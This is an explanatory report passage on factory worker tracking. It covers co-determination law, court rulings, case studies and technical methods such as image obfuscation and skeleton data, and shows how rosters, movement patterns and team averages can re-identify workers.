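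An employer in China does not need consent if the data are necessary for managing staff under lawfully adopted workplace rules or a collective contract. India's 2023 Act has a similar exemption, but China's has an extra condition because its labour law requires employers to consult staff or their representatives before adopting rules that directly affect workers' vital interests. An employer that skips this consultation may find it harder to use the exemption, although much depends on how independent the representatives are.

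## What changes when workers have a say in the system?

The GDPR requires employers to seek workers' views on an impact assessment "where appropriate", but employers can then go ahead as planned. Works councils in Germany and Austria have more power, because an employer generally needs their agreement before it switches on a system that can monitor people. Needing this agreement limits what data the employer may collect and how it may use them. It is less clear whether having a say also makes tracked work less stressful. The closest comparison covers only two factories, and in two research projects meant to win workers' trust, company staff judged the results instead of the workers concerned.

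### How German co-determination works

Co-determination means that the employer cannot act alone. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act applies it to the "introduction and use of technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance" of employees, as translated in IOE's *Labour court decision on video surveillance for distance monitoring during Covid 19*.

German courts read "designed" broadly. According to Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, the works council can have a say even if a device is merely suitable for monitoring. The alliance estimates that 80 per cent of IT applications reveal something about their users' performance or behaviour. A camera that inspects gaskets at a one-person station would probably count as suitable, even if the employer has no interest in monitoring the operator. An expert can check what a device is able to record, so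 workers don't have to rely on the employer's stated intentions, which they can't check.

The procedure usually runs like this:

1. The employer tells the works council about the planned system.
2. The two sides negotiate a works agreement, a contract that binds the employer and applies directly to the plant's employees.
3. If they can't agree, either side can call in a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from both sides and a neutral chair. Its decision replaces the agreement.
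4. If the employer starts the system without an agreement, the works council can ask a labour court to stop it.

A German works council cannot permanently veto cameras, because the conciliation board can approve them over its objection, usually with conditions. Austrian works councils have more power over the most intrusive systems. Video surveillance and other controls that affect human dignity are illegal in Austria without a works agreement, according to Eurofound's *Austria* (2023), and no board can override the council's refusal.

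During the pandemic, a German company used camera images to check whether employees were keeping their distance. It sent the images abroad and anonymised them there. A court found in 2020 that the company had violated the works council's rights. The transfer also broke an existing works agreement. Anonymising the images later did not help the company, because it had already collected recognisable images of its staff.

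Works agreements matter more because German legislation on employee data gives little detail. Middel's *Workplace surveillance* describes a failed attempt to introduce more detailed rules.

### A ban with exceptions at ZF WABCO

ZF WABCO, a German maker of braking systems for trucks, has a framework works agreement that covers every system processing employee data. Holger Schott, a member of the company's works council, describes it in *We must rule out performance and behavioral monitoring* (2022), an interview published by the German metalworkers' union IG Metall. The agreement starts from a general ban on processing personal data, but the company can get an exception for a particular system if it has a good reason. The agreement rules out monitoring of performance or behaviour from the start for all systems.

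Schott points out that the GDPR has the same structure, since it forbids using personal data without a legal ground. In practice, though, the works council examines a system before it starts, while a regulator usually hears about it after a complaint.

In his experience, most requests depend on the company's legitimate interests, and the two sides often disagree about whether an interest is legitimate. It helps to ask whether the company really needs each piece of data, and very often the system works without personal data. His favourite example is a form that asks for a place, a date and a signature. Nobody needs the place, but people fill it in out of habit.

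The same question applies to a tablet that shows assembly instructions. Suppose the vendor's standard settings record each worker's login and the start time, end time and errors for every job. The tablet needs the login to check that the worker is trained for the job, but doesn't have to store it afterwards. Engineers need the errors to find faulty parts. Planners need only the weekly average time for each job. With these changes, the company can still plan production and trace defects, but it can no longer rank its assemblers by speed.

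Schott also says that making a profit is not a legal ground for processing data. That goes further than the law, since the EU's Court of Justice accepted in October 2024 that a commercial interest can be legitimate if the other conditions are met. A works council that relied on data-protection law alone would therefore struggle to reject a tracking system just because its purpose is higher output, but co-determination still lets it negotiate about the system.

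The interview gives only the works council's side. Schott doesn't say how many exceptions the council has granted, who checks that the company keeps to them or how long it stores the data, so it is hard to judge how strict the agreement is in practice.

### What could a camera agreement contain?

Employers and works councils seldom publish their camera agreements. In *A safer, faster, leaner workplace?*, Stroud and Weinel (2020) studied plans to use camera drones in a German and an Italian steelworks, each with at least 12,000 employees. They mention that agreements negotiated with unions and works councils at the sites give workers some protection beyond data-protection law, but they don't quote any clauses. The drones were meant to find gas leaks and damaged roofs. They could also film anyone working nearby, which is a good reason for an agreement to cover equipment according to what it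 can record.

The hypothetical car-seat factory plans ten days of posture cameras at five stations. Its impact assessment sets out how management intends to use the cameras. A works agreement would turn those intentions into duties that the works council can enforce, and it could add clauses like these.

| Clause | Possible addition | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Any new purpose needs a new agreement | Managers decide later to score pace |
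| Access | A personal login for everyone who may see the data | Several people share one account, so nobody knows who looked |
| Retention | Written confirmation from the vendor that it holds no copies | Data survive on a server outside the factory |
| Discipline | The ban on using the data against workers binds the employer | A safety record becomes evidence against a worker |
| Changes | New software functions stay off until the works council agrees | An update adds a feature nobody discussed |
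| Audit | The works council can inspect the settings and access log, with an expert paid by the employer | Nobody can check the other clauses |

The clause on discipline offers less protection in Germany than it appears to. In June 2023 the Federal Labour Court decided a case about a foundry worker whose employer accused him of leaving before a paid extra shift. The evidence came from a clearly visible camera at the factory gate. The court held that an employer and a works council cannot stop a court from considering evidence, and that footage from open surveillance of deliberate misconduct is generally admissible, even if the employer did not fully comply with data-protection law. A rule requiring the employer to delete recordings, if obeyed, therefore protects workers better than a promise not to use them.

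### Agreements cannot undercut data-protection law

A works council can also agree to too much, for example by accepting year-round filming in return for a higher bonus even though some employees object. Until recently, German labour courts gave employers and works councils some leeway to depart from the GDPR's requirements, according to CMS's *European Court of Justice*.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ended that in *MK v K GmbH* (2024). In 2017 a German company transferred employee data to its American parent company's server to test Workday, a cloud-based personnel system. A provisional works agreement permitted the transfer of certain data, such as names and work telephone numbers, but the company also sent other data, including salaries, home addresses and tax numbers. The employee who sued chaired the works council.

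The EU's Court of Justice ruled that a collective agreement on employee data must comply with the GDPR's general rules as well as its special provision on employment. The general rules include data minimisation, the need for a legal ground and stricter conditions for health and biometric data. The parties to the agreement may have some discretion over what data processing is necessary, but national courts must be able to review their decision fully.

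The case then returned to Germany, where the Federal Labour Court decided it in May 2025. According to a digest by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the German court held that transferring data beyond what the works agreement permitted was unnecessary, and that losing control of the data was a form of damage. The employee received 200 euros.

So a works agreement can add protection but not remove it. If the seat factory's works council accepted year-round filming, a single assembler could still ask a judge whether the filming was necessary. Employers lose some of the legal certainty that was one attraction of an agreement, but in Germany they still need an agreement before they can switch on the cameras.

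### Bargaining over cameras in the United States

American factories have no works councils, so workers need a union to have a collective say. In 1997 the National Labor Relations Board ruled on a dispute at a Colgate-Palmolive plant in Indiana, where an employee had found a hidden camera in the air vent of a men's restroom. The union had asked to negotiate about hidden cameras, and the company had argued that it did not have to.

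The board disagreed. An employer must bargain over working conditions, but not over decisions at the core of running a business, such as which products to make. The board compared hidden cameras to drug tests and lie detectors, which employers already had to bargain over. All three are methods of investigating employees, and their results can get someone fired. The board did not consider using them a core business decision.

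In 2003 a federal appeals court upheld a similar order against National Steel, which had more than 100 visible cameras at its plant in Illinois as well as hidden ones. The company feared that negotiations would reveal where the hidden cameras were. The judges replied that the two sides could bargain over general rules without disclosing every location.

A union can use these rulings to demand information and negotiations about AI cameras too, because the employer could use the recordings for discipline. But the employer only has to negotiate in good faith. If talks reach a genuine deadlock, it can generally go ahead with its last offer, whereas a German employer would have to persuade a conciliation board. A union may also have given up its right to bargain by signing a contract that lets management decide on security measures.

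### A Belgian car plant and an Italian supplier

Pesole and Cetrulo provide the most detailed evidence of what happens on the line when workers help to shape a system. To compare the Belgian car plant with the Italian parts supplier, they visited both sites and interviewed 17 people in Belgium and 13 in Italy, including managers, team leaders and safety specialists. They spoke to workers without supervisors present.

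Both companies monitor production closely. At the company in Belgium, unresolved problems on the line trigger automatic messages to a team leader's superiors, with six or seven levels of escalation up to the chief executive. At the company in Italy, operators log in with a personal badge, and the system prompts them about every two hours to collect statistics on the product. At the end of each shift, the production manager receives an automatic email with the output of every workstation.

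| | Belgian car plant | Italian supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce | About 7,000, with around 20 leaving each week | 49, with almost no turnover |
| Representation | Unions, which management consults before it introduces new technology | No union, but two elected representatives |
| Introduction of software | Formal training for new staff, who have no say in the design | Gradual tests on the line, with changes based on operators' comments |
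| Operators' influence on their work | Very little | Some, including paid suggestions for improvements |

The Italian company's IT specialist designed the software's screens using workers' suggestions. Employees who propose an improvement get a lump sum if the company adopts it, and twice as much if it concerns health or safety. When productivity rose, the company added a daily break, partly because operators spend most of the shift alone in closed work cells.

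Pesole and Cetrulo conclude that worker participation explains much of the difference between the two plants. Work became more intense in both, but the Italian workers reported less stress and more satisfaction. In Belgium, managers weigh output against health risks when they set the workload, and the team leader and safety adviser join only in the final stages. Long-term harm to health is also easier to neglect than accidents because it is harder to measure.

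A comparison of two factories cannot establish that participation caused the differences between them. A company with 49 employees can ask everyone's opinion, whereas a plant that makes a car every minute has less room for individual adjustments. The average employee at the Italian company has been there for 15 years. At the Belgian plant, 20 people leave each week, or about 15 per cent of the workforce a year, so many operators leave before they know the system well enough to improve it. Stable employment may have made participation possible rather than the other way round. Pesole and Cetrulo acknowledge that size and position in the supply chain matter. They also put temporary agency workers in Belgium at almost half the workforce in one passage and about 10 per cent in another.

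The type of work could also explain part of the difference. Pesole and Cetrulo cite a field study by Krzywdzinski, Evers and Gerber of wearable devices in 16 German manufacturing companies. Companies with repetitive manual jobs used the devices to standardise work further. In highly automated plants, where people mainly look after machines, workers gained skills, though their work could also become more intense.

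The factory with unions gave operators less influence over the software. Its management properly informed the unions, which largely accepted the system as necessary to compete. But an agreement in principle to buy a system doesn't give operators a chance to change what appears on their screens. The Italian workers had that chance, but only because management offered it. They had no comparable right to block a system if a new manager stopped listening.

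### Can a privacy analysis be made readable?

Worker representatives often receive technical documents that they can't assess. In *Transforming Privacy Artifacts into Accessible Reports for Non-Technical Stakeholders*, Pfister, Sauerwein and colleagues (2026) from the University of Innsbruck tried to solve this with language models. They worked with the German company EKS InTec on two proposed camera systems. One would check assembly and pause the work when it detects a mistake. The other would measure how long workers take, to find inefficiencies.

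The method has five steps:

1. Engineers describe the system, draw a diagram of where the data go and list possible attacks with STRIDE, a standard security checklist. The researchers used three of its six categories: disclosure of information, impersonation and tampering.
2. A language model turns the diagram into text, which a person can check for mistakes.
3. Another model rewrites the system's purpose and requirements in everyday language.
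4. Another explains, for each threat, what could happen, how it would affect workers and what protection the engineers plan.
5. A last model combines the texts into a report. Workers or their union then accept the plan or send it back for changes.

In the assembly example, video goes from the camera to a nearby computer, which sends the mistakes it detects to a cloud service. According to the report, an unauthorised person might see the footage and use it for surveillance, and encryption would make it unreadable to them.

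To test the method, the researchers also wrote a report by hand for each system. An expert from the industrial partner compared the versions without knowing which was which, and scored them from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including correctness and completeness. The generated reports scored at least as well as the handwritten ones on every quality. For the assembly system, they scored two points higher on completeness, conciseness and understandability. The generated reports still contained unexplained abbreviations, and the expert found their separate sections on similar threats repetitive.

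One person's scores for two systems are weak evidence, especially as that person was not a worker or a union representative. Pfister and colleagues plan to interview workers and union representatives next. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for most of the writing. Newer models would probably write better reports, but better writing would not correct the engineers' mistakes. In one case, the engineers proposed encryption against an attacker who might already hold the key. The model repeated this contradiction, so a union representative could have been reassured by a protection that does not work.

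A more basic problem is that the STRIDE checklist looks for people who misuse a system or break into it, while the workers who refused sensors at the Danish brewery feared their own management. The second camera system records workers' assembly times, and the worst outcome for them may be that it works as planned and a manager uses those times against them. Encryption does not prevent that. Pfister and colleagues intend to try other methods, including some designed for privacy.

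They also hope that clearer reports will make workers more willing to accept tracking. That may not happen, since the Turkish metalworkers who understood their systems best reported the most pressure. A good report should make a bad system easier to reject, so workers' acceptance is a poor measure of its success.

### Anonymous tracking at a detergent factory

Diversey, which makes professional cleaning products, wanted to know why it took so long to switch its packaging line in Enschede, in the Netherlands, from one product to another. *Ethical task tracking of operators in agile manufacturing* (Surendranadha Panicker, 2021), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes a camera system that followed the operators as they moved between machines.

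The operators' concerns influenced the design. In interviews at the factory, they were wary of anyone at Diversey being able to watch them. Managers asked to see video from particular times, but Surendranadha Panicker refused and set up the system to store only a random number for each person, their position, speed and nearest machine, and 18 points on the body. The factory put up posters explaining the project. An earlier attempt to use a camera at the factory's wrapping machine had failed, and according to the thesis, this project was better received because of closer contact with the operators.

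The safeguards had gaps. The plant manager discussed the project with the operators and then signed the consent forms for all of them, which would not count as valid individual consent under the GDPR. Operators could raise concerns with the process improvement team, but the thesis rejects an individual right to opt out because the data had to be complete.

A poster promised that tracking would be "completely anonymous", but according to the thesis itself, someone could work out who an operator was from the shift roster. Two operators normally ran the line at a time, so anyone with the roster had a 50 per cent chance of guessing the right one. The operator who fixed a stoppage also entered the error report, so a report that included a login would identify the person whose track led to the broken machine.

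The finished dashboard showed the routes people took, where they spent the most time and which machines they visited most often. Four people from Diversey's process improvement team and management, but no operators, evaluated it on three hours of data. They liked it, and one said an analysis that used to take five or six people could now be done without anyone.

The original plan was to give operators the data too, so they could see what the camera recorded and learn from it. After the evaluation, Surendranadha Panicker concluded that the results were more relevant to the process team, technical staff and management. But the people who reached that view were the ones who would use the dashboard. The thesis warns against using the system to classify operators by performance, yet its plan for future versions includes individual performance analysis. The operators had influenced the first version,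 but they had no agreement that would bind the next one.

### Should workers see their own data?

Workers with access to the data can spot mistakes in it. If a tablet records a job as slow when the parts arrived late, the assembler is most likely to know the reason. At the Italian supplier, operators can see the problems that occurred at their workstation on the previous shift.

Access to their own data does not by itself give workers control. Assemblers at Denso could see their own times, but managers received alerts about them too. No trial has yet shown that a dashboard for factory workers reduces stress or injuries over a long period.

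Privacy measures can also make it harder for workers to see their own data. At Diversey, the random numbers meant that nobody could look up one operator's data. This made it harder for a manager to follow an individual, but it also meant that operators could not ask for their own records or have them deleted. A personal dashboard needs some link to a person, such as a code. If only the worker has the code, they can see their own record and management cannot. If management has it too, the dashboard is another performance file that the worker can also read.

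Workers can influence what equipment is used without seeing any data, as LEGO workers did when they turned down smart glasses. But once a system is running, they can't negotiate well about its results if only the employer has seen them.

### Where a say falls short

Many factories have no works council or union to negotiate for workers. German employees can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff, but they have to organise the election themselves. Fewer than one in ten eligible workplaces have a council. Large companies usually have one, so councils cover roughly four in ten private-sector employees. In the United States, about 6 per cent of private-sector workers belong to a union.

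In Austria, an employer without a works council needs each worker's consent for controls that affect human dignity. This prevents the employer from deciding alone, but workers again face the pressure to agree that makes consent at work doubtful.

Even representatives with strong rights may not use them fully. According to Eurofound's *Works councils oppose electronic surveillance*, an older account of the Austrian rules, works councils often lacked the expertise to do so. Schott thinks that a council needs a basic understanding of data protection but can bring in outside experts for the rest. Since 2021, a German works council that has to assess AI no longer has to prove that it needs an expert, whom the employer pays.

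Representatives don't always have the same interests as everyone they represent. Schott says that involving employees helps the union recruit members. A council might also give up some privacy to save jobs, and temporary workers may have little influence on the decision. At the Belgian plant, agency staff and permanent employees have different arrangements for representation and consultation.

Checking whether an employer keeps an agreement is harder than signing one. Suppose a factory's access log shows 2,000 look-ups of tracking data in a year, ten of them for a forbidden purpose. If the works council checks 100 at random, each improper look-up has a 5 per cent chance of being in the sample. The chance that the council misses all ten is about:

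0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, or 60 per cent

The council would have to check about 410 look-ups for a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one misuse. Even then, it might not recognise it, because a team leader with permission to look for injuries can use the same screen to look for slow workers. An audit works better if the agreement keeps the system from storing individual times, since the council then needs to check only a setting.

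## Can a tracking system work with less data about people?

Many tracking systems could do their job with less data about people. The hypothetical seat factory filmed fewer stations on fewer days, which cut its hours of filming by almost 99 per cent. A factory can also reduce what each hour of filming records, or what it keeps afterwards. These measures make it harder for outsiders to recognise a worker. They protect workers much less from their employer, which knows its staff, has the shift roster and controls the settings.

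The table lists seven options. The first few avoid recording recognisable people, while the last two collect everything and restrict its use later.

| Option | What it hides | What it leaves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim the camera at the product | Most of the worker | Hands, and the station's output | Software can't assess posture |
| Use a depth sensor without colour | Skin colour, text, most of the face | Height, body shape, movement | Similar activities are harder to tell apart |
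| Analyse on the camera and delete the picture | The picture | Whatever result the camera sends | Nobody can check a disputed alert |
| Keep only skeleton data | Face, clothes, surroundings | Body proportions and way of moving | Engineers can't see tools or bins |
| Obfuscate the image | Face, and often the surroundings | Outline and movement | Errors with small objects and extreme postures |
| Report by team | Individual results | Clues when someone is absent | Problems at one station disappear in the average |
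| Delete early | The past | Copies, and decisions already taken | Long comparisons become impossible |

### Recording less in the first place

Pointing the camera at the product removes the most data about people. De Coninck, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Computer Vision for Industry*, worked with a software company that had stopped using cameras to monitor production after workers raised concerns. The system they tested looks for planks on a conveyor belt in a woodworking shop. The number of planks shows how much the shop produces, and a long gap between planks shows that the belt has stopped. Neither measurement requires data about the employee at the belt, although the cameras still film that person.

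Narrowing the camera's view would keep most of the employee out of the picture without affecting the plank count. But the camera then couldn't detect a strained back, and at a one-person station the plank count would still be that person's output.

A depth sensor measures the distance to each point in its view. Without a colour camera beside it, it records no skin colour, no printed text and little of the face, but it does record the shape of the body. It can also measure height directly. If a sensor hangs 3.00 metres above the floor and the top of a worker's head is 1.22 metres below it, the worker's height is:

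3.00 − 1.22 = 1.78 metres

In a small team, that may be enough to show who the worker is.

Researchers hung a depth camera over a real workstation where people bend metal sheets in a fixed sequence of steps. Software that used the depth images to recognise the current step was right 63 per cent of the time, and made mistakes because the body has a similar shape in different steps. Precision rose to 85 per cent when the software relied on the worker's position, the objects in view and signals from other equipment. The system worked better with a less detailed analysis of the body, although data from a machine can also identify its operator. Some depth cameras also record colour, as those in the car-door study did, so buyers need to check the hardware.

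A camera with its own processor can analyse the picture, send on only the result and delete the picture at once, as in the seat factory's plan. How much this protects workers' privacy depends on what the result contains. A second-by-second record of one person's back movements still reveals a good deal about them, unlike a count of bends per station.

De Coninck, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *Securing workers and workspaces*, argue that running the best pose-estimation software on every camera is often impractical. It needs a lot of computing power, and somebody has to maintain and update every device. Vendors may also not want to install confidential software on a customer's cameras. The devices planned for Toyota each contain a processor, so some vendors evidently consider on-device processing feasible, but those devices also store video, so processing footage on the camera doesn't mean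 that the camera deletes it.

If the system deletes each picture immediately, nobody can go back to it to find out whether an alert was false. Someone has to check a sample in person, as the seat factory's ergonomist does.

Designers of head cameras face a similar choice. According to *EgoVeil* (2026), a mechanical shutter stops the camera from recording a sensitive scene but also loses information that might be useful later. Software that blurs or masks the video afterwards keeps more of that information, but a weak blur leaves sensitive details visible.

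A system that keeps only skeleton data discards the worker's face, clothes and surroundings. Its posture measurements are almost as accurate, because the software calculates posture from the joints anyway. But an ergonomist who sees only the skeleton can't tell, for example, that a low bin made the worker bend.

### How learned obfuscation works

If a factory wants a central server to find workers' joints, it can alter the images before they leave the camera, but simple methods have serious drawbacks. Software that blurs each person it detects leaves anyone it misses fully visible. Blurring the whole image hides everyone, but a blur strong enough to protect people also prevents the server from finding their joints.

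Researchers at Ghent University and Flanders Make, a Belgian research centre for manufacturing, train a neural network to alter the image instead. De Coninck, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Privacy-Aware AI-Based Ergonomic Analysis*, describe the method, which has five steps:

1. A small network, the obfuscator, turns the camera image X into an altered image O(X).
2. An ordinary pose-estimation program looks for joints in the altered image. The researchers do not change this program, so a factory could keep using software it already has. The program's errors give a number, L_pose.
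3. A second network, the deobfuscator D, tries to rebuild the original image from the altered one.
4. Training adjusts both networks at once. The deobfuscator gets better at rebuilding the image, while the obfuscator learns to make rebuilding harder without hiding the joints.
5. After training, the researchers discard the deobfuscator. Only the obfuscator is meant to run at the camera.

The deobfuscator's objective is to make the difference between the original and the rebuilt image as small as possible:

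L_deobf = (X − D(O(X)))²

The obfuscator's objective is to make this quantity as small as possible:

L_obf = L_pose − α × L_deobf

The minus sign means the obfuscator scores better when the rebuilt image is worse. The number α sets how much weight privacy gets relative to accuracy, and the 2026 study set it to 20.

Some invented values show how the trade-off works. Suppose the present filter has a pose error of 2.0 and a rebuilding error of 0.04. A stronger filter raises them to 2.3 and 0.08, and an even stronger one to 3.5 and 0.10:

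present filter: 2.0 − 20 × 0.04 = 1.2

stronger filter: 2.3 − 20 × 0.08 = 0.7

strongest filter: 3.5 − 20 × 0.10 = 1.5

Training would favour the middle one. The strongest filter hides a little more, but the software then loses too many joints.

This method doesn't require anyone to tell the network which details are sensitive. This is useful because factories rarely have footage labelled by identity or gender, and a list of sensitive details could leave something out. The disadvantage is that the training measures privacy by how well a network can rebuild the pixels, and an image can be hard to rebuild but still show how somebody walks.

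The 2026 version also adds random noise. For each pixel, the obfuscator sets how much the noise may vary, and the objective rewards it for adding more:

L_obf = L_pose − α × L_deobf − β × (total size of the noise)

The network learns to put most of the noise in the background, because noise on a worker's elbow makes the elbow harder to find. The filter's main purpose was to hide tools and equipment that could reveal a company's trade secrets, so the employer has its own reason to want one.

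### Three industrial cases

De Coninck and colleagues tried learned obfuscation on three tasks, each with a partner company. They measured accuracy with mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when software finds what it should and falls when it makes false detections.

| | Woodworking | Vehicles that avoid people | Ergonomic assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footage | 395 images from three cameras in a workshop | 1,800 images from a working warehouse | About 87,000 images of 20 volunteers in a laboratory |
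| Task | Find planks | Find people in the vehicle's way | Find joints and score the posture |
| Accuracy on altered images | 0.73 for large planks, 0.23 for small ones | About 0.6 | About 0.78 in the 2026 study |
| Accuracy on original images | 0.74 for large planks, 0.40 for small ones | Higher, but software had drafted the correct answers | Software's own reading served as the correct answer |

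In the woodworking case, the filter lowered the score by 2 per cent for large planks and 43 per cent for small ones. A factory could therefore use it when counting boards but might have trouble counting screws.

The vehicle case had the largest loss of accuracy, probably because the camera moves and the researchers had few images. Still, at a privacy score of 8 out of 10, accuracy with ordinary blurring did not get above 0.2. The privacy score comes from PerceptAnon, a program trained on people's judgements of how anonymous an altered image looks.

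Using altered video for ergonomic assessment needs the most caution. In the first test, the software found joints with a score of about 0.75, but in 14 per cent of cases it could not match a person in the altered images with the original. The 2026 study reduced such failures to 5 per cent. It also compared risk scores from the altered and original video, using a scale of 1 to 10 divided into no, low, medium and high risk. The two scores were identical in 27 per cent of cases and fell in the same risk group in 53 per cent.

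The average error was about 1.5 points, but the largest errors involved unusual postures. In one case, a worker in a deep forward bend scored 8 points lower than with the original video. Frequent errors like this would undermine a system meant to find dangerous postures. De Coninck and colleagues note that the training footage contained few high-risk postures, so more examples might help.

The researchers also interviewed the partner companies, whose feedback concerned practical use more than algorithms:

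- The ergonomics company objected that the filter also hides tools and the height of the workbench, which an ergonomist needs to see. It expected some operators to feel uneasy about several cameras even with the filter on.
- The woodworking partner asked whether blurring people would be enough, since the learned filter costs some accuracy. It also needs sharper images than the 640 by 640 pixels the filter can handle.
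- The vehicle developer cared most about missed people, because a false alarm only slows the vehicle down while a miss can cause a collision. It needs reliable detection within 6 to 8 metres and at least 10 to 15 images a second.

A vehicle that only has to detect whether someone is in its way could instead analyse the original image on board and delete it within a second. This would avoid losing accuracy where it matters most for safety.

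### How much does the filter really hide?

The 2026 study compared the learned filter with simpler methods. De Coninck and colleagues tested what an outsider could still find in the altered images by training software to detect three tools, including a branded drill. Such software scored 0.89 on the original images.

| Method | Finding joints | Looks anonymous (0–10) | Finding tools after retraining |
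|---|---|---|---|
| Learned filter with noise | 0.78 | 8.0 | 0.67 |
| Learned filter without noise | 0.62 | 4.9 | 0.75 |
| Strongest blur of the whole image | 0.26 | 5.4 | 0.71 |
| Replacing people with artificial figures | 0.97 | 4.7 | 0.87 |

The learned filter with noise has the best balance in this comparison, but the last column shows a weakness that the privacy score doesn't reflect. Software trained only on ordinary images scored 0.01 on the noisy ones, which would be near-perfect protection, but the same kind of software scored 0.67 after training on altered images. An employer can easily produce such training images by running its own footage through its own filter.

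These tests concerned tools, and De Coninck and colleagues did not test whether software could be trained to recognise the workers. In 2025 they listed that as future work. Their industrial partners warned that colleagues who know a worker might still recognise them by gait, posture or habits, especially in a small team.

### Can software recognise a person from movement alone?

People can recognise each other's movements without seeing a face. In 1977, psychologists filmed six people so that only eight points on the body were visible, and friends identified them correctly 38 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for a random guess. Software does much better. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used recordings of 55,541 people playing a game in which they slice blocks in time to music. The software identified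 players from the position and angle of the head and both hands relative to the blocks and other objects in the game.

After training on five minutes of data per person, the software could pick a player out of more than 55,000 people with 94 per cent accuracy from 100 seconds of movement and 73 per cent from 10 seconds. Fixed characteristics such as height are enough to identify people in groups of up to about 500, according to Nair and colleagues, and a production team is far smaller than that.

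Skeleton data contain more points on the body. According to *Anonymization for Skeleton Action Recognition* (2021), software identified the person in a skeleton recording 80 per cent of the time, and the right person was among its first five guesses 97 per cent of the time. The recordings showed 40 people, so random guessing would be right 2.5 per cent of the time. Software also determined gender correctly in 87 per cent of cases, even for people who were not in its training data.

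Other evidence suggests that people are harder to identify when circumstances change. In *A Systematic Investigation of Device Combinations and Spatial Representations*, Moore, Do and colleagues (2023) had 45 people assemble toy pipes in virtual reality, a task closer to factory work than a music game. Software trained on data from the same session matched more than 95 per cent of samples to the right person. Accuracy fell to about 46 per cent when the training data came from a session within the same hour in which the same people assembled a different object.

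A larger comparison had a similar result. *Motion-Based User Identification across XR and Metaverse Applications* (2025) tested whether software could recognise people across different virtual-reality programs. Accuracy was about 83 per cent within the same program but only about 18 per cent across programs, according to XR Hub Würzburg's *Motion-Based User Identification* (2025).

An assembler who does the same job at the same station every day resembles someone using the same program, which may make the assembler easier to recognize. However, *CorVS+* (Kano, Mori and colleagues, 2025) notes that the movements an industrial task requires often mask a person's own way of walking. None of these studies tested recognition on a real production line, so its accuracy there is uncertain. A factory that relies on anonymity should assume that recognition is possible until it has tested its own data.

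Engineers can reduce the risk of people being identified by storing less than the full skeleton. Storing only joint angles removes body size, one of the easiest clues to identity. Storing speeds instead of positions also helps. In the pipe-assembly study, the best identification accuracy fell from 96 per cent with positions to 68 per cent with speeds. Both methods still leave the rhythm of a person's movements in the data.

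### The latest defences for skeleton data

Researchers have also tried to alter skeleton data so that software can recognise the action but not the person. One of the newest attempts, *MIRAGE* (Carr, Che and colleagues, November 2026), uses a network that shifts the joints in every frame by about 21 centimetres on average, based on the movement so far. It works while the camera runs because it doesn't need the rest of the recording.

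They tested the defence on laboratory recordings of the same 40 people and compared it with earlier methods. The attacker in these tests knows the defence and trains on altered data. The table shows the results from one widely used recognition program.

| Skeleton data | Action recognised | Person identified |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89.1% | 75.4% |
| Defence published in 2021 | 88.7% | 69.4% |
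| Carr and colleagues' defence | 83.9% | 43.4% |
| Movement transferred to another person's body | 55.4% | 12.2% |

The new defence keeps most of the information about actions and considerably reduces identification, but the strongest attacker still identified people 49.3 per cent of the time, compared with the 2.5 per cent expected from guessing. Transferring the movement to somebody else's body hides identity much better but makes almost half of the actions unrecognisable.

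The figures for actions come from software trained on altered data. Existing software, trained only on ordinary skeletons, recognised just 37 per cent of the actions. A factory would therefore have to retrain its software before it could use the new defence at full strength.

An average can also hide large differences between people. One program that had not adapted to the defence could identify the person in about 10 per cent of recordings on average, but in 44 per cent for the most exposed person. Someone with an unusual build or an old injury might be that exposed. A factory that gives its workers only the average, even an accurate one, could therefore mislead the person who most needs the protection.

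Carr and colleagues say that nobody should describe their method as anonymisation to the people in the data. They recommend combining it with restricted access, contractual limits on recipients or short retention. Their tests do not cover anyone who can see the original data or controls the system that alters them, which in a factory means the employer.

### How a shift roster undoes anonymity

An employer can usually identify a tracked worker without recognising their gait, because other records contain the names. Suppose person 17 appears in a tracking file at station 4 on Tuesday from 6:00 to 14:00. If the roster lists only one assembler at station 4 for that shift, anyone with both documents can identify person 17.

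*Privacy and Confidentiality in Process Mining* (2021) describes a linkage attack, in which someone uses background knowledge to identify people in a file that contains no names. The work-order records from a tablet are vulnerable to this attack because they form an event log, a time-stamped list of steps in a process. *Quantifying the Re-identification Risk of Event Logs for Process Mining* (2020) estimates that an attacker with the right background knowledge could re-identify every case in some published logs.

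Job rotation helps less than it might seem. Suppose 40 people rotate between stations and shifts, and each keeps the same random number for several weeks. Someone with the roster can compare each person's working days with the days on which number 17 appears. If a colleague has a 50 per cent chance of matching on any one day, the expected number of colleagues who match for ten days in a row is:

39 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.04

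If a tracking system keeps the same number for each worker from shift to shift, someone could compare the shifts recorded under a number with the roster. Over enough shifts, almost certainly only one person would fit. This takes longer when teammates work many of the same shifts, but they rarely share every holiday and sick day. Giving everyone a new number each shift would prevent this comparison, and engineers who want to improve workstations would lose little. However, someone could still use the roster to identify the person at a one-person station.

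Smartphones can also reveal workers' identities. Kano and colleagues designed software to identify workers in video from warehouse ceiling cameras, where faces are hard to see and people may wear uniforms. The software compares how fast each unnamed person in the video moves and turns with data from the motion sensors in workers' phones. If a person stops and turns when a certain phone does, the software links the two.

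Kano and colleagues tested the method on real warehouse work. Of 96 tracks of workers carrying phones, the software matched 70 to the right phone and 3 to the wrong one, and left 23 unmatched. Most failures involved short tracks. When the matches were weighted by duration, 99.5 per cent were correct. The researchers did the matching openly, to help plan shifts and layouts, but the method would work just as well on video that a company had described as anonymous.

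Regulators take such extra information into account. The UK regulator's guidance, ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, says that a number assigned to someone can be an indirect identifier. EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which the EU's regulators published for consultation in July 2026, state that whether data are anonymous may depend on who holds them. The same joint positions could therefore be anonymous for a research laboratory that lacks the roster, but personal data for the factory that has it.

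### What a team average gives away

Some employers promise that managers will see only team figures. Suppose ten assemblers do the same job and the report shows an average of 60 seconds per cycle. One day, one of them is absent and the other nine average 58 seconds. If the nine kept their usual pace, the absent worker's time is:

10 × 60 − 9 × 58 = 600 − 522 = 78 seconds

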